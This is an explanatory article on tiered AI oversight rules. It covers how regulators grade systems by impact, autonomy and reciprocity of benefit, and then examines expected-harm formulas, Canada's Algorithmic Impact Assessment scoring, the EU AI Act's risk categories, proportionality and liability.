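# Tiered oversight rules that tie an AI system's impact, autonomy and reciprocity to required safeguards

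## What a tiered oversight rule is

A tiered oversight rule sorts AI systems into classes, or tiers, and sets safeguards for each. Safeguards are duties and limits, such as publishing a notice, undergoing an audit, having a person approve each decision, or capping how much the system may do alone. Governments, standards bodies and companies write such rules because "AI" covers very different things. The OECD (2022), an intergovernmental economic organisation, opens its framework for classifying AI systems with the examples of a virtual assistant, a self-driving vehicle and an algorithm that recommends videos to children. Their benefits and risks have little in common, and they call for different policies.

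The rule works in two steps. The first is a function *T* that takes a system's grades on a few chosen properties, *x*, and returns a tier, *T*(*x*). The second is a function *S* that takes the tier and returns a set of safeguards, *S*(*T*(*x*)). A threshold is a value at which *T* changes from one tier to the next. "System" here means a system in a particular use. The same forecasting method can plan a firm's deliveries or help it decide whom to hire, and the OECD notes that the policy implications differ, so *T* may well return different tiers for the same code.

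Separating the grading of systems from the choice of safeguards lets a regulator add an audit to a tier without regrading any systems. It also lets two people agree that a system belongs in the top tier while disagreeing about what that tier should require.

*The urban right to AI* (2026), a dissertation on AI in the planning and design of public space, sorts city governments' AI systems into three tiers and sets safeguards for each. Tier 1 covers low-impact internal analytics, which need documentation, internal disclosure and periodic review. Tier 2 covers systems that support planning and maintenance decisions. These need public notice, a project charter and review by a deliberative group of participants. Tier 3 covers systems that materially influence how the city allocates resources, or that produce representations the public sees. These need checkpoints throughout their life, readiness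 for an independent audit, and a means of recourse that people can enforce.

In most tiered rules, each tier also keeps or strengthens every duty of the tier below. If duties are either present or absent, *S*(1) is contained in *S*(2), *S*(2) in *S*(3), and so on. If duties come in degrees, each is at least as strict one tier up. For example, an earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* set no training requirements at Level I. It required documentation at Level II, documentation and courses at Level III, and documentation, recurring courses and a check that staff completed them at Level IV. *Calibrate Accountability Inputs to Risk Levels* (2024), from NTIA, the US agency for telecommunications and information policy, describes a related "baseline plus" approach, in which every system meets a common standard and riskier systems take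 on additional obligations.

Without this condition, moving up a tier could release a company from a duty, which would give companies a reason to seek the higher tier. The condition also means that an assessor who places a system in too high a tier wastes money but doesn't reduce anyone's protection. Drafters do not always state it. The city scheme above lists public notice under Tier 2 and does not repeat it under Tier 3. Presumably the duty still applies, but an enforceable rule would have to say so. A tier that bans systems outright is a special case, because safeguards such as audits don't apply to a prohibited system.

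### The Switch, the Ladder and the Matrix

The first step, assigning a tier based on a system's properties, can take several forms. Mökander, Sheth and colleagues (2023), in *The Switch, the Ladder, and the Matrix*, reviewed earlier attempts to classify AI systems for governance and found three mental models behind them. They judge each model by whether it catches the systems that need oversight and leaves out the rest, whether non-experts can apply it easily, and whether it stays stable as the technology changes. No model does well on all three criteria.

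The Switch classifies a system as either in or out of scope, using a few requirements that are each necessary and together sufficient. Mökander and colleagues give the example of a 2020 definition from the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, which covers computer-controlled systems that carry out a task with little or no human intervention, make decisions by independent inference and adapt to their context. Such a test is easy to remember, and most people can apply it, but it draws one line across a continuum. This definition would exclude a fixed formula that ranks applicants for a flat, however much harm it did, because the formula does not adapt, yet it would include a spam filter that learns from its mistakes. Mökander and colleagues conclude that a Switch is workable only as an initial screen, followed by a flexible process that picks out the cases needing scrutiny.

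A Ladder uses ordered levels of risk instead of a single dividing line. In 2018, the German Data Ethics Commission proposed one with five levels, which Mökander and colleagues describe as follows.

| Level | Potential for harm | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or negligible | No special measures |
| 2 | Some | Requirements such as transparency duties, or monitoring |
| 3 | Regular or significant | Additional measures such as approval before use |
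| 4 | Serious | Additional measures such as a live interface for constant supervision |
| 5 | Untenable | Complete or partial ban |

The commission measured potential for harm by how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. Neither depends on how the software works, so a Ladder stays usable as the technology changes, and it fits the risk procedures that large organisations already run. But someone has to assess each use in advance, usually without knowing the probabilities, and may have reasons to understate the risk. Executives under pressure to cut costs may not want many uses flagged as risky, and a developer may prefer to deal with a problem quietly rather than refer it to a committee that could stop the project.

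A Ladder also loses information, because two systems can reach the same rung for different reasons. One may act quickly and on its own, while another makes slow decisions that nobody can appeal. Both must then have the same safeguards, although the first mainly needs a way to slow or stop it and the second mainly needs a complaints procedure.

The Matrix classifies systems along several dimensions at once, which keeps the reasons separate. The standard example, the OECD framework, has five dimensions: people and planet, economic context, data and input, the AI model, and task and output. These break down into finer characteristics, such as how widely an organisation has deployed the system, whether users can opt out of its output, and how far it acts without a person. This detail can help identify a particular remedy. For instance, knowing how it collected its data helps an organisation choose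 a method for correcting bias before training.

The Matrix takes effort to fill in, partly because its dimensions overlap. Healthcare is a critical sector, but a hospital's time-tracking software isn't a critical system, so the "sector" entry is misleading without the "function" entry. Categories tied to current techniques also go out of date. Three properties with five grades each already give 125 combinations, and no regulator is going to write 125 sets of duties. The OECD framework avoids this problem by classifying systems as a basis for risk assessment without attaching safeguards. Anyone who wants to attach duties has to group the Matrix's cells into a handful of tiers.

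The three models are closely related. Mökander and colleagues describe the Switch as a Ladder with two rungs and the Ladder as a Matrix with one dimension, and they expect organisations to mix them. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act combined two of them, using a Switch to decide what counted as an AI system and a Ladder to decide which systems needed more oversight. The researchers' comparison covers voluntary frameworks inside organisations, which limits how far it applies to law, because a court needs to know which side of a boundary a system is on, while a firm can tolerate some vagueness.

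### Impact, autonomy and reciprocity of benefit

A rule can use any property that someone can grade. Three matter most here.

*Impact* is the severity, reach, likelihood and duration of a system's effects on people and society. It includes effects on affected persons, meaning anyone whose life the system changes, whether or not they use it.

*Autonomy* is how far a system acts without a person deciding or approving each step.

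*Reciprocity of benefit* is the extent to which the people who bear a system's risks also share in its benefits. It is high when users take a risk for their own benefit and low when one group benefits while another bears the risk.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) separates autonomy from capability, which is how well a system can perform a task. It treats autonomy as a design decision about how far an agent operates without its user's involvement. A highly capable agent that must consult its user before every action therefore has low autonomy, while an agent that does sums unsupervised in the background has high autonomy even if its only tool is a calculator. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly defines each level of autonomy by the rights a system exercises with no human present at the moment of action, and treats the level as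 a choice for each class of task.

Sources differ on how far autonomy is separate from capability. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, define autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control. They distinguish it from efficacy, goal complexity and generality, but "capacity" suggests what a system could do rather than what its operators let it do. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) goes further and grades autonomy as a capability, the ability to carry out long sequences of actions in complex environments without needing supervision. It also notes that the international standard ISO/IEC 22989 defines autonomy by the absence of human oversight. Stanford Law School's *AI Classification*, a one-table scheme that ties four levels to permit requirements, combines long-term autonomy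 with self-replication and greater-than-human intelligence in its top level. The table has no obvious row for a highly intelligent system that acts only with permission, or for a less intelligent one that acts without it.

How a rule defines autonomy affects its safeguards. One of the most common safeguards is a cap on autonomy, such as requiring a person to approve each action. A deployer can meet that requirement without changing the model if autonomy means what the system is allowed to do unsupervised. An approval step would never lower the grade if autonomy meant what the model could do, so the design-based definition is more useful for a tiered rule. Capability still counts as part of impact, because what a system can do limits how much good or harm can follow.

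### Which properties existing rules use

Laws mostly base their tiers on impact, which they usually call risk. The EU law regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025). Amendments in 2026 kept the risk-based approach and mainly moved deadlines, according to *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Canada's federal government also uses impact. Its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire whose score places an automated decision system at one of four levels. In the United States, NTIA likewise distinguishes tiers based on a system's risk from tiers based on its capability.

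Transport regulators have used autonomy as a criterion the longest. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that regulators of self-driving vehicles have typically used a single scale of driving automation, and frameworks for AI agents have since borrowed the idea of numbered levels. Reciprocity has no comparable place in regulation and comes chiefly from ethics, where theories of fair risk address when one person may expose another to danger for someone else's gain.

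Some recent proposals combine impact and autonomy but leave out reciprocity. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, grade a system on its capability, its autonomy, the consequences of its domain, and its declared use and safety record, then assign it the highest tier that any of these indicates. They argue that two equally capable systems can pose very different risks if one acts more independently. Their tiers mainly determine who may access a system, and none of their criteria measures who benefits. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), which deals with systems that plan and run experiments, would scale governance to the severity, probability and reversibility of harm, the scale of operation and the level of autonomy, among other factors. It mentions distributing benefits, but as a task for the human institutions around the system rather than a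 criterion for grading it.

No standard scheme combines impact, autonomy and reciprocity of benefit, so a tiered rule that used all three would have to draw on separate lines of work. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) comes closest to combining them. Its six design principles include bounded autonomy, reciprocal benefit, reversibility and distributed governance. But the theory has no tiers or thresholds, and its support comes from a mathematical model and simulations, not from observation of real systems. It also uses reciprocity in a different sense. Chakraborty scores how well an AI system supplies what a human needs and how well the human supplies what the system needs, such as data, energy and maintenance. Whether a tenant gains anything from software that a landlord bought is a question about two people, and the system's needs are irrelevant to it.

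### Three test systems

Three invented systems show what such a rule would do. Each will receive a grade from 0 (none or almost none) to 4 (a very high degree) for impact, autonomy and reciprocity. A high grade for impact or autonomy is a reason for more oversight, but for reciprocity a low grade should cause concern.

The first system is a tenant-screening score, which a company sells to landlords to predict how reliably an applicant will pay rent. The software only produces the score, and the landlord decides who gets the flat. The landlord is both the customer and the user. The applicant is an affected person who did not choose the score, may not know it exists, and can be refused a home because of it.

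The second is a coding agent that works inside a firm's test repository, a copy of the firm's software kept for experiments. It writes code, runs it and fixes errors for hours without asking anyone. It cannot reach the live product, customers' data or anything else outside the repository, and the firm's engineers decide whether to adopt its code.

The third is a companion chatbot for adults. It remembers earlier conversations and sends its replies without a person checking them first, but it cannot spend money or contact anyone except its user. The user who enjoys its company may also come to depend on it.

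## The case for matching safeguards to risk

The usual argument for tiers is that oversight should be proportionate:

- Safeguards cost money and delay benefits.
- AI systems differ in expected harm, which is the severity of each possible harm weighted by its probability.
- Regulators or companies can know these differences in advance.
- So the duties on a system should rise with its expected harm.

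A regulator who matches safeguards to risk would require more of a company selling tenant-screening scores than of a firm running a coding agent in a test repository. A wrong score can keep someone from renting a home, while bad code stays in the repository unless an engineer adopts it.

One argument for matching safeguards to risk is that safeguards are a burden. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) examines the tests that EU law requires of the most advanced general-purpose models. It counts the money, computing power and staff time that a test takes, and also its intrusiveness, since a tester may need access to sensitive parts of a model or have to interrupt its use. But telling users that they are talking to a machine takes almost no money or effort, so the burden is no reason to exempt low-risk systems from that duty.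 The argument supports tiers only for safeguards that are burdensome enough to justify limiting their use.

The argument also has a gap, because high expected harm is a reason to impose a safeguard only if the safeguard would reduce the harm. Shavell (2000), in *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance*, calls a precaution cost-justified if it costs less than the expected reduction in harm. If no audit would detect what makes a system dangerous, an audit would waste money however great the danger. EU law has a similar condition. Mougan and colleagues explain that a measure must be suitable (reasonably effective for a legitimate aim) and necessary (no less restrictive measure would work as well), and that its burden must not clearly outweigh its benefit.

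### A formula for expected harm

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, split the expected loss from a decision into three factors:

E[Loss] = *P*(*F*) × *P*(*H* | *F*, *A*) × E[*S* | *H*]

*P*(*F*) is the chance that the system fails. *P*(*H* | *F*, *A*) is the chance that a failure becomes harm when the level of automation is *A*, a number from 0 to 1. E[*S* | *H*] is the average severity of harm when it occurs.

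A hypothetical AI agent that pays a firm's invoices fails in one action in a hundred. If a person approves each payment, a fifth of those failures cause harm, compared with four-fifths without approval. Each harmful failure costs €10,000 on average.

- With approval: 0.01 × 0.2 × €10,000 = €20 per action
- Without approval: 0.01 × 0.8 × €10,000 = €80 per action

Approval prevents €60 of expected harm per action, so it is worth requiring if it costs less than that. The cost should include the approver's time, the delay, and any correct payments that the approver blocks by mistake. Changing only the severity gives the following results.

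| Average severity | Expected harm with approval | Expected harm without approval | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| €1,000 | €2 | €8 | €6 |
| €10,000 | €20 | €80 | €60 |
| €100,000 | €200 | €800 | €600 |

If approval costs €30, it loses a net €24 per action in the first row and saves a net €570 in the last, which supports making safeguards proportional to risk. The result also depends on the approver. If they approve every action, the chance of harm stays at 0.8 and approval is worthless, even when €100,000 is at risk.

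The formula follows from the rules of probability, given some assumptions. Srivastava and Sah assume that harm occurs only after a failure, and that the level of automation does not affect how often the system fails. They admit that the second assumption may not hold. For example, a company might test a highly automated system more thoroughly, or an automated system might handle more decisions and so meet more unusual cases. The formula also holds only if severity is the same at every level of automation, because *A* does not appear in the last factor. But Srivastava and Sah point out that an agent's errors can compound over many steps before anyone notices. Writing E[*S* | *H*, *A*] would fix this, but someone would then have to estimate severity separately for each level of automation.

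The most troublesome assumption for tiered rules is that harm requires a failure. The tenant-screening score could predict missed rent accurately and still shut people out of housing. The companion chatbot could make a user dependent because it works well. To cover such cases, expected harm must include the chance of harm when nothing has failed. If one in a thousand of the invoice agent's error-free actions also caused €10,000 of harm, expected harm would rise by 0.99 × 0.001 × €10,000, or €9.90 per action. An approver looking for errors would not catch these harmful actions.

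The severity figure also depends on whose losses it counts. Srivastava and Sah give the hypothetical example of a lender that handles 1,000 credit applications a month. The system fails on 3% of them, and each harm costs $50,000. Human review cuts the chance that a failure becomes harm from 0.85 to 0.15, which lowers the expected monthly loss from $1,275,000 to $225,000 and easily justifies spending $100,000 on reviewers. The $50,000 consists of fines, legal costs and damage to the lender's reputation, so a wrongly refused applicant counts only to the extent that the refusal costs the lender money. A regulator using the formula would have to add the applicant's losses.

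Srivastava and Sah leave measurement of the three factors to future work. Their only real case is Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty software update. They estimate the firm's maximum exposure at $500 million, multiply by 0.9 and solve for the chance of failure that would produce the $440 million loss, which is about 0.98. But 0.9 is their grade for the firm's automation, and the formula requires the probability of harm at that grade. One actual loss also isn't enough to determine an expected loss, and many other combinations of the three factors would give $440 million. The formula helps show which quantity a safeguard is supposed to change, but it doesn't yet provide numbers that a regulator could put into a rule.

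### Knowing the risk in advance

The premise that people can know the risks beforehand is the weakest of the three. The EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) finds every part of that definition ambiguous.

The probability of harm depends on what counts as the event. With approval, the invoice agent causes harm in 0.2% of its actions, but over 1,000 independent actions the chance of at least one harm is about 86%. Both figures are correct, and a company that wants a low tier will prefer the first. Some events are also too rare or too new for anyone to have data on them. A company that estimates probability only from observed harms has a reason to collect less data, because if it observes no harms, its estimate is zero. Gasiola and colleagues call this sort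 of manoeuvre "risk hacking".

Severity is no easier to measure. A privacy violation may leave no visible damage, a home may be worth more to its owner than to the market, and freedom of expression can't be converted into money. Gasiola and colleagues answer that people can often rank harms they can't price. Courts do this when they decide that one right outweighs another in a particular case.

Ranking may be enough, since a tiered rule only needs to sort systems into a few groups. Gasiola and colleagues favour a "severity-first" method, which grades severity first and estimates probability only for systems that could cause serious harm. This saves effort and addresses a flaw in using expected harm to measure risk. A one-in-100-million chance of a €1 billion disaster has an expected cost of €10, half that of the invoice agent with approval. Few people would want the same oversight for both,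 especially as the tiny probability is likely to be a guess.

When a system's risk is unknown, a regulator can begin with cheap tests and require more demanding ones only if the results are worrying. Mougan and colleagues illustrate this with three tests of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. The cheapest, HonestCyberEval, shows the model the section of code that contains the flaw. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed without it. A pass is only weak evidence of danger, so the regulator would then move to BountyBench, which is closer to how security experts work, or to the larger and more expensive CyberGym. This makes it easier to match safeguards to risk, because the regulator doesn't need to know the risk at the start. But Mougan and colleagues concede that there is no settled method for deciding when the information from a test justifies its burden.

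### Is the EU AI Act truly risk-based?

The EU AI Act puts the proportionality argument into law. It bans some uses, sets strict requirements for others it lists as high-risk, and imposes few or no requirements on most systems. The legal scholar Martin Ebers thinks risk-based regulation is the right approach but that important parts of the Act don't follow it.

Ebers criticizes the EU's AI Act partly because it has no proper risk-benefit analysis. EU law on medical devices lets a manufacturer justify a risk by showing that the benefits outweigh it, so an opaque diagnostic system might be acceptable if it were more accurate than a transparent one. Ebers finds no clear way to make that case under the Act. The European Commission must consider benefits when it adds uses to the high-risk list, but he wants them to be a separate criterion, weighed against the risks.

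Gasiola and colleagues disagree, and argue that the Act does balance harms against purposes. For example, it bans emotion recognition in the workplace but makes an exception for medical uses. The two positions are fairly close. Legislators may well have weighed benefits when they drew up the categories, as the exception suggests, but that doesn't help a provider whose particular system does an unusual amount of good, because exemption from the high-risk list requires showing that the system poses no significant risk.

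Ebers also argues that the categories rest on little evidence. The Commission acknowledged that robust evidence of harm from AI was scarce, and it relied heavily on public consultations, some of whose questions came with suggested answers. During the negotiations, the European Parliament and the Council proposed further bans and high-risk areas with little or no justification. Ebers concludes that the categories are a political compromise and "largely arbitrary". Any law that tries to prevent harm from a new technology will have to rely on incomplete evidence, but lawmakers should still explain their categories and revise them as evidence comes in.

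He also objects that the Act does not classify systems case by case. A tool that finds duplicate records can count as high-risk because of the sector it serves. Its provider can claim an exemption, but has to justify and document the claim. Health software that falls outside the legal definition of a medical device may avoid most duties, even if it poses real risks to patients.

Supporters of fixed categories argue that they are predictable and easy to apply. A company can read the list before it builds anything, and an inspector can check what a system is for without estimating any probabilities. In *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann defends leaving most systems alone under the Act, partly because this saves enforcement resources. Case-by-case classification would require an assessment of every system, including each spam filter. Regulators could hardly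 do all of this themselves, so much of the work would fall to providers, who gain most from a low risk rating. Gasiola and colleagues warn that letting providers and deployers choose the method could put systems in too low a category.

The Act combines a fixed list with an exemption, which corrects some bad classifications but makes risk hacking possible again. More individual assessment is worthwhile only if the misclassifications it prevents would do more harm than the added burden of assessment. Ebers's examples show that the list misclassifies some systems, but they don't show how often this happens or that assessors working case by case would make fewer mistakes.

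### Harms that should not be traded

Another objection is that some harms do not belong in a cost-benefit calculation. Ebers, following the legal scholars Karen Yeung and Lee Bygrave, argues that an act either violates a fundamental right or does not. Violations may differ in scale and in how much someone is to blame, but that doesn't let a regulator rank them on a continuum from trivial to serious and accept the less serious ones.

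Adding up harms and benefits can also hide what happens to individuals, even when every number is accurate. Suppose a screening score saves each of 100,000 landlords €10 and costs each of ten applicants €90,000. The score passes a comparison of totals, because the benefit is €1 million and the harm is €900,000, although ten people are badly harmed to save others small sums.

The usual reply is that a tiered rule can include bans and minimum duties. A regulator can prohibit some uses whatever their benefits, and give every affected person certain protections, such as a way to complain, whatever the system's tier. Costs and benefits then determine only what each tier adds to that minimum. Teichmann describes the Act in roughly these terms, using a safety engineering principle called ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". On this reading, the law bans intolerable risks and permits others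 only if the provider keeps reducing them until the cost of further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. This standard can require safeguards that cost more than the harm they prevent. In the invoice example, a regulator might still require approval at €70 per action, although it prevents only €60 of harm.

Gasiola and colleagues add that courts already assess how seriously a measure interferes with a right when they decide whether the measure is proportionate. Courts sometimes even put a monetary value on the interference, as when the EU's judges ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully transferred to another country. Gasiola and colleagues also accept that interference with the core of a right always outweighs a system's purpose.

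The reply rebuts the claim that tiers must allow trade-offs on every harm. It leaves open which harms should be banned, and the Act's bans have exceptions. For example, police may use live facial recognition in public to look for missing persons, under strict conditions. Someone who thinks such surveillance violates a right will see the exception as a trade-off that the ban was supposed to rule out.

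### Uniform duties and liability

A regulator could avoid classification by giving every system the same duties. This is simple, and nobody can escape a duty by arguing for a lower tier. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) shows the disadvantage. In the model, a party spends *x* on care, *p*(*x*) is the resulting chance of an accident, and *h* is the harm if one happens. The best level of care minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, so it rises with *h*. A regulator who can't observe each party's *h* has to set one standard, and the best single standard suits the average *h*. Parties that pose less risk than average then spend too much on care, and riskier parties spend too little.

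A tier also sets a uniform standard, but for a smaller group. If the systems in a tier are similar, the average is a good guide to each one and the error shrinks, though it never quite disappears. Uniform duties still make sense where a safeguard is cheap, which is why the "baseline plus" approach that NTIA describes starts with a common standard.

Liability after harm needs no classification either. Whoever causes harm pays for it, and so has a reason to prevent it. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is for AI's creators to be "liable for what they build and generate" (Wright, 2026, *Don’t Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers*). A US bill, the AI LEAD Act, relies on liability to make developers careful and prescribes no particular development steps, according to a summary from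 the Senate Judiciary Committee.

Liability is attractive because companies usually know more about their own systems than a regulator does, but it only works if the company expects to pay. In Shavell's model, a party with assets *y* and a chance *q* of facing a lawsuit minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*q* min(*h*, *y*), so it has too little reason to take care if *q* is below 1 or *y* is below *h*. Suppose victims of the invoice agent sue half the time. Approval still prevents €60 of harm but saves the firm only €30 in expected payouts, so the firm will turn down an approval step that costs €40. A firm with €1 million in assets has even less reason to care whether a disaster causes €100 million or €1 billion of harm, since it can lose at most €1 million either way.

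Current law makes these problems worse for AI agents. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the main US hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own, and that it is unclear whether the developer or the business using the agent is to blame. The law professor Gabriel Weil warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human "and yet no one could be liable". In Europe, the withdrawal of a proposed AI Liability Directive also left gaps, which Jahangir (2026) discusses with a member of the European Parliament in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

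Legislators could close some of these gaps. Stanciuc describes a draft bill from Representative Lori Trahan that would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, wants a similar rule for catastrophic harm from the most powerful systems, because victims cannot prove negligence when the evidence is inside the developer's laboratory. Such rules would make cases easier to win, but they wouldn't give a company the assets to pay for a catastrophe.

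Shavell finds that combining liability with duties imposed in advance is generally best, unless the threat of liability is too weak to add anything or so complete that regulation is unnecessary. With both in place, the required standard can be lower than under regulation alone, because liability pushes the riskier parties to do more than the minimum. A tier's duties therefore need not be strict enough for the most dangerous system in it, provided that victims can sue and the company can pay.

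The three test systems differ in how well self-interest and liability encourage care. The firm running the coding agent bears most of the loss if the agent ruins the test repository, so it has good reason to be careful even without regulation or lawsuits. A rejected tenant may never learn that a score existed, and a chatbot user who becomes dependent over several months would struggle to prove what caused it. Liability is likely to be weak for both systems, which strengthens the case for imposing duties before harm occurs.

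## How a system's impact is graded

An assessor grades a system's impact by estimating the severity, reach, likelihood and duration of the harm it could do. The assessor estimates severity and likelihood for each person exposed, and duration on the assumption that nobody intervenes. The assessor also needs to know how reversible the harm is, meaning whether someone could undo it and what that would take.

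Duration and reversibility are easy to confuse. A false entry in a credit file can do damage for years, even though a clerk can delete it in a minute. A false fraud alert may block a bank card for only an hour but make the owner miss a flight, which nobody can undo.

Article 7 of the EU AI Act uses similar components. Before the European Commission adds a use to the high-risk list, it must consider how intense the harm could be, how many people it could affect, and how easily someone could correct or reverse the outcome. It must also consider how much people depend on the outcome and whether they can opt out. A wrongful rejection by the only benefits office does more damage than one by a lender with competitors, because the claimant can't apply elsewhere.

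### What a single number hides

The simplest way to combine these components is to multiply them. The table does this for three invented systems, with the severity of a day's harm measured on a scale where a traffic jam is 1.

| System | People exposed | Chance of harm to each | Severity per day | Days | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation app that sends drivers into traffic jams | 1,000,000 | 50% | 1 | 1 | 500,000 |
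| Benefits software that wrongly stops payments | 5,000 | 2% | 50 | 100 | 500,000 |
| Medical software that causes a lasting injury | 10,000 | 0.01% | 50 | 10,000 | 500,000 |

Few regulators would treat these systems alike, even though their totals are equal. The drivers are late and soon forget about it. The 100 people who lose their benefits need a fast appeal. If an appeal restored their payments after ten days, their total would fall to 50,000. An appeal would not help the injured patient, who needed someone to test the software before a hospital used it.

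The totals also depend on how the assessor compares different kinds of harm, and no measurement can settle which comparison is right. Someone who thinks a day without income is 200 times as bad as a traffic jam, rather than 50, would give the benefits software four times the navigation app's total.

A rule can limit these problems by setting a minimum grade for any system that has a realistic chance of causing death or permanent injury, however few people it affects. Recording the separate estimates next to the grade also helps.

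The assessor must also decide whether to grade the system before or after safeguards. Suppose human approval lowers a system's grade from 3 to 2, and the rule requires approval only at grade 3. The operator could then drop the approval step, which would raise the grade back to 3. Grading before safeguards avoids this loop, but it gives no credit to an operator who has made a dangerous system safer. Canada's government gives a little credit for safeguards.

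### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which is a questionnaire, for systems that make or support administrative decisions. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* describes these as decisions that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. A department fills in the questionnaire when it begins designing a system and again before putting it into use, and must publish the final results.

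The Government of Canada's current version, dated 28 May 2026, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, or what the department does to manage that risk. Each answer carries points, and the areas have different maximum scores.

| Area | Questions | Maximum score |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
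| *All risk areas* | *65* | *169* |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| De-risking and mitigation measures | 37 | 67 |
| *All mitigation areas* | *41* | *77* |

The impact questions cover rights, equality, dignity, privacy, health, economic interests and the environment, as well as how long a decision lasts and whether it is reversible. Other questions include whether the algorithm keeps learning in use, whether it can explain its outputs, and whether the system uses personal information.

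The risk answers add up to a raw impact score, *R*, and the mitigation answers to a mitigation score, *M*. The current score, *C*, is then:

*C* = *R* if *M* is below 80% of its maximum

*C* = 0.85 × *R* if *M* is 80% of its maximum or more

Since 80% of 77 is 61.6, a department needs 62 mitigation points to earn the deduction. The current score, as a percentage of the 169 points available, determines the level. An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's directive also described how long the effects at each level would typically last and how reversible they would be.

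| Level | Score | Impact | Typical effects (earlier version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0% to 25% | Little or none | Reversible and brief |
| II | 26% to 50% | Moderate | Likely reversible and short-term |
| III | 51% to 75% | High | Difficult to reverse and ongoing |
| IV | 76% to 100% | Very high | Irreversible and perpetual |

Suppose a department builds software that recommends whether to approve claims for a disability benefit, and its answers give a raw score of 96.

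- With 61 mitigation points, the department gets no deduction. The score is 96 ÷ 169, or 56.8%, which is Level III.
- With 62 mitigation points, the current score is 0.85 × 96, or 81.6. Dividing by 169 gives 48.3%, which is Level II.

One point of mitigation therefore changes the level. Under the earlier version of the directive, that change would have decided whether a human had to make the final decision. The other 61 points made no difference, because the formula gives no partial credit.

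The deduction is too small to change the level of most projects. It can move a project down to Level II only if the raw score is between 51% and about 59%, and down to Level III only if it is between 76% and about 88%. A project with a raw score of 95% stays at Level IV whatever safeguards its department promises. Carrying out the measures that a level requires doesn't lower the level either, unless the department completes a new assessment with updated information.

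The Government of Canada has published an assessment of a model that helps employment insurance officers decide which cases to handle first. On an earlier version of the questionnaire, the model got a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. The mitigation score was too low for a deduction, so the current score was also 30, which put the model at Level I.

Adding up the answers creates the same problem as multiplying the components. A project with the worst possible answers on impact and no other points would score 52, or 30.8%, and land at Level II. A project with no impact points could reach Level III with maximum scores for project, system and data, a total of 94 points, or 55.6%. Real projects won't look like either of these, since a system that can ruin someone's life will usually score points for its data and its decision too. But the formula doesn't guarantee that an irreversible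 decision lands at Level III or IV, where the descriptions in the earlier directive would suggest it belongs.

Another weakness is that departments must choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. This encourages risk hacking, because a department can keep its score low by not finding out. Requiring departments to assume the worst until someone has checked would give them a reason to investigate.

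In *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, Kaye (2024) reports that officials have repeatedly revised the questionnaire's criteria and scoring, and call the assessment a work in progress. An earlier version from the Government of Canada had 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions. Revisions let officials fix mistakes, but scores from different versions can't be compared directly.

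### The EU's list of uses

Under the EU AI Act, a system's grade depends mainly on its purpose. The European Commission describes four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or none.

The unacceptable level consists of prohibited practices, and the Commission counts nine of them:

- harmful manipulation and deception
- harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities
- social scoring
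- assessing or predicting the risk that an individual will commit a crime
- untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases
- emotion recognition in workplaces and education
- using biometric data to deduce certain protected characteristics
- real-time remote biometric identification in public places for law enforcement
- generating intimate images without consent, or child sexual abuse material

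The first eight have applied since February 2025. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act to add the ban on intimate images and abuse material, which has applied since 2 December 2026. A provider may not sell a system intended to generate such material. It also may not sell one that can foreseeably and reproducibly generate it, unless the provider has taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent this. Under this ban, a system's grade therefore depends on its safeguards as well as its use. The law may ban one image generator and permit another with the same abilities because only the second has effective filters.

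A permitted system can become high-risk by two routes, one for regulated products and one for listed uses.

The product-safety route applies when an AI system is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one. The product must also need a third-party conformity assessment, which is an outside check that it meets the legal requirements. AI used in robot-assisted surgery is an example.

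The European Union narrowed this route in 2026 because legislators thought the old definition of a safety component was too broad. A component now counts if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software that stops lift doors from closing on a passenger would count, but software that only shortens waiting times would not, unless its failure could endanger someone. The amendments also stopped the Act's high-risk requirements from applying directly to machinery. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the EU's machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

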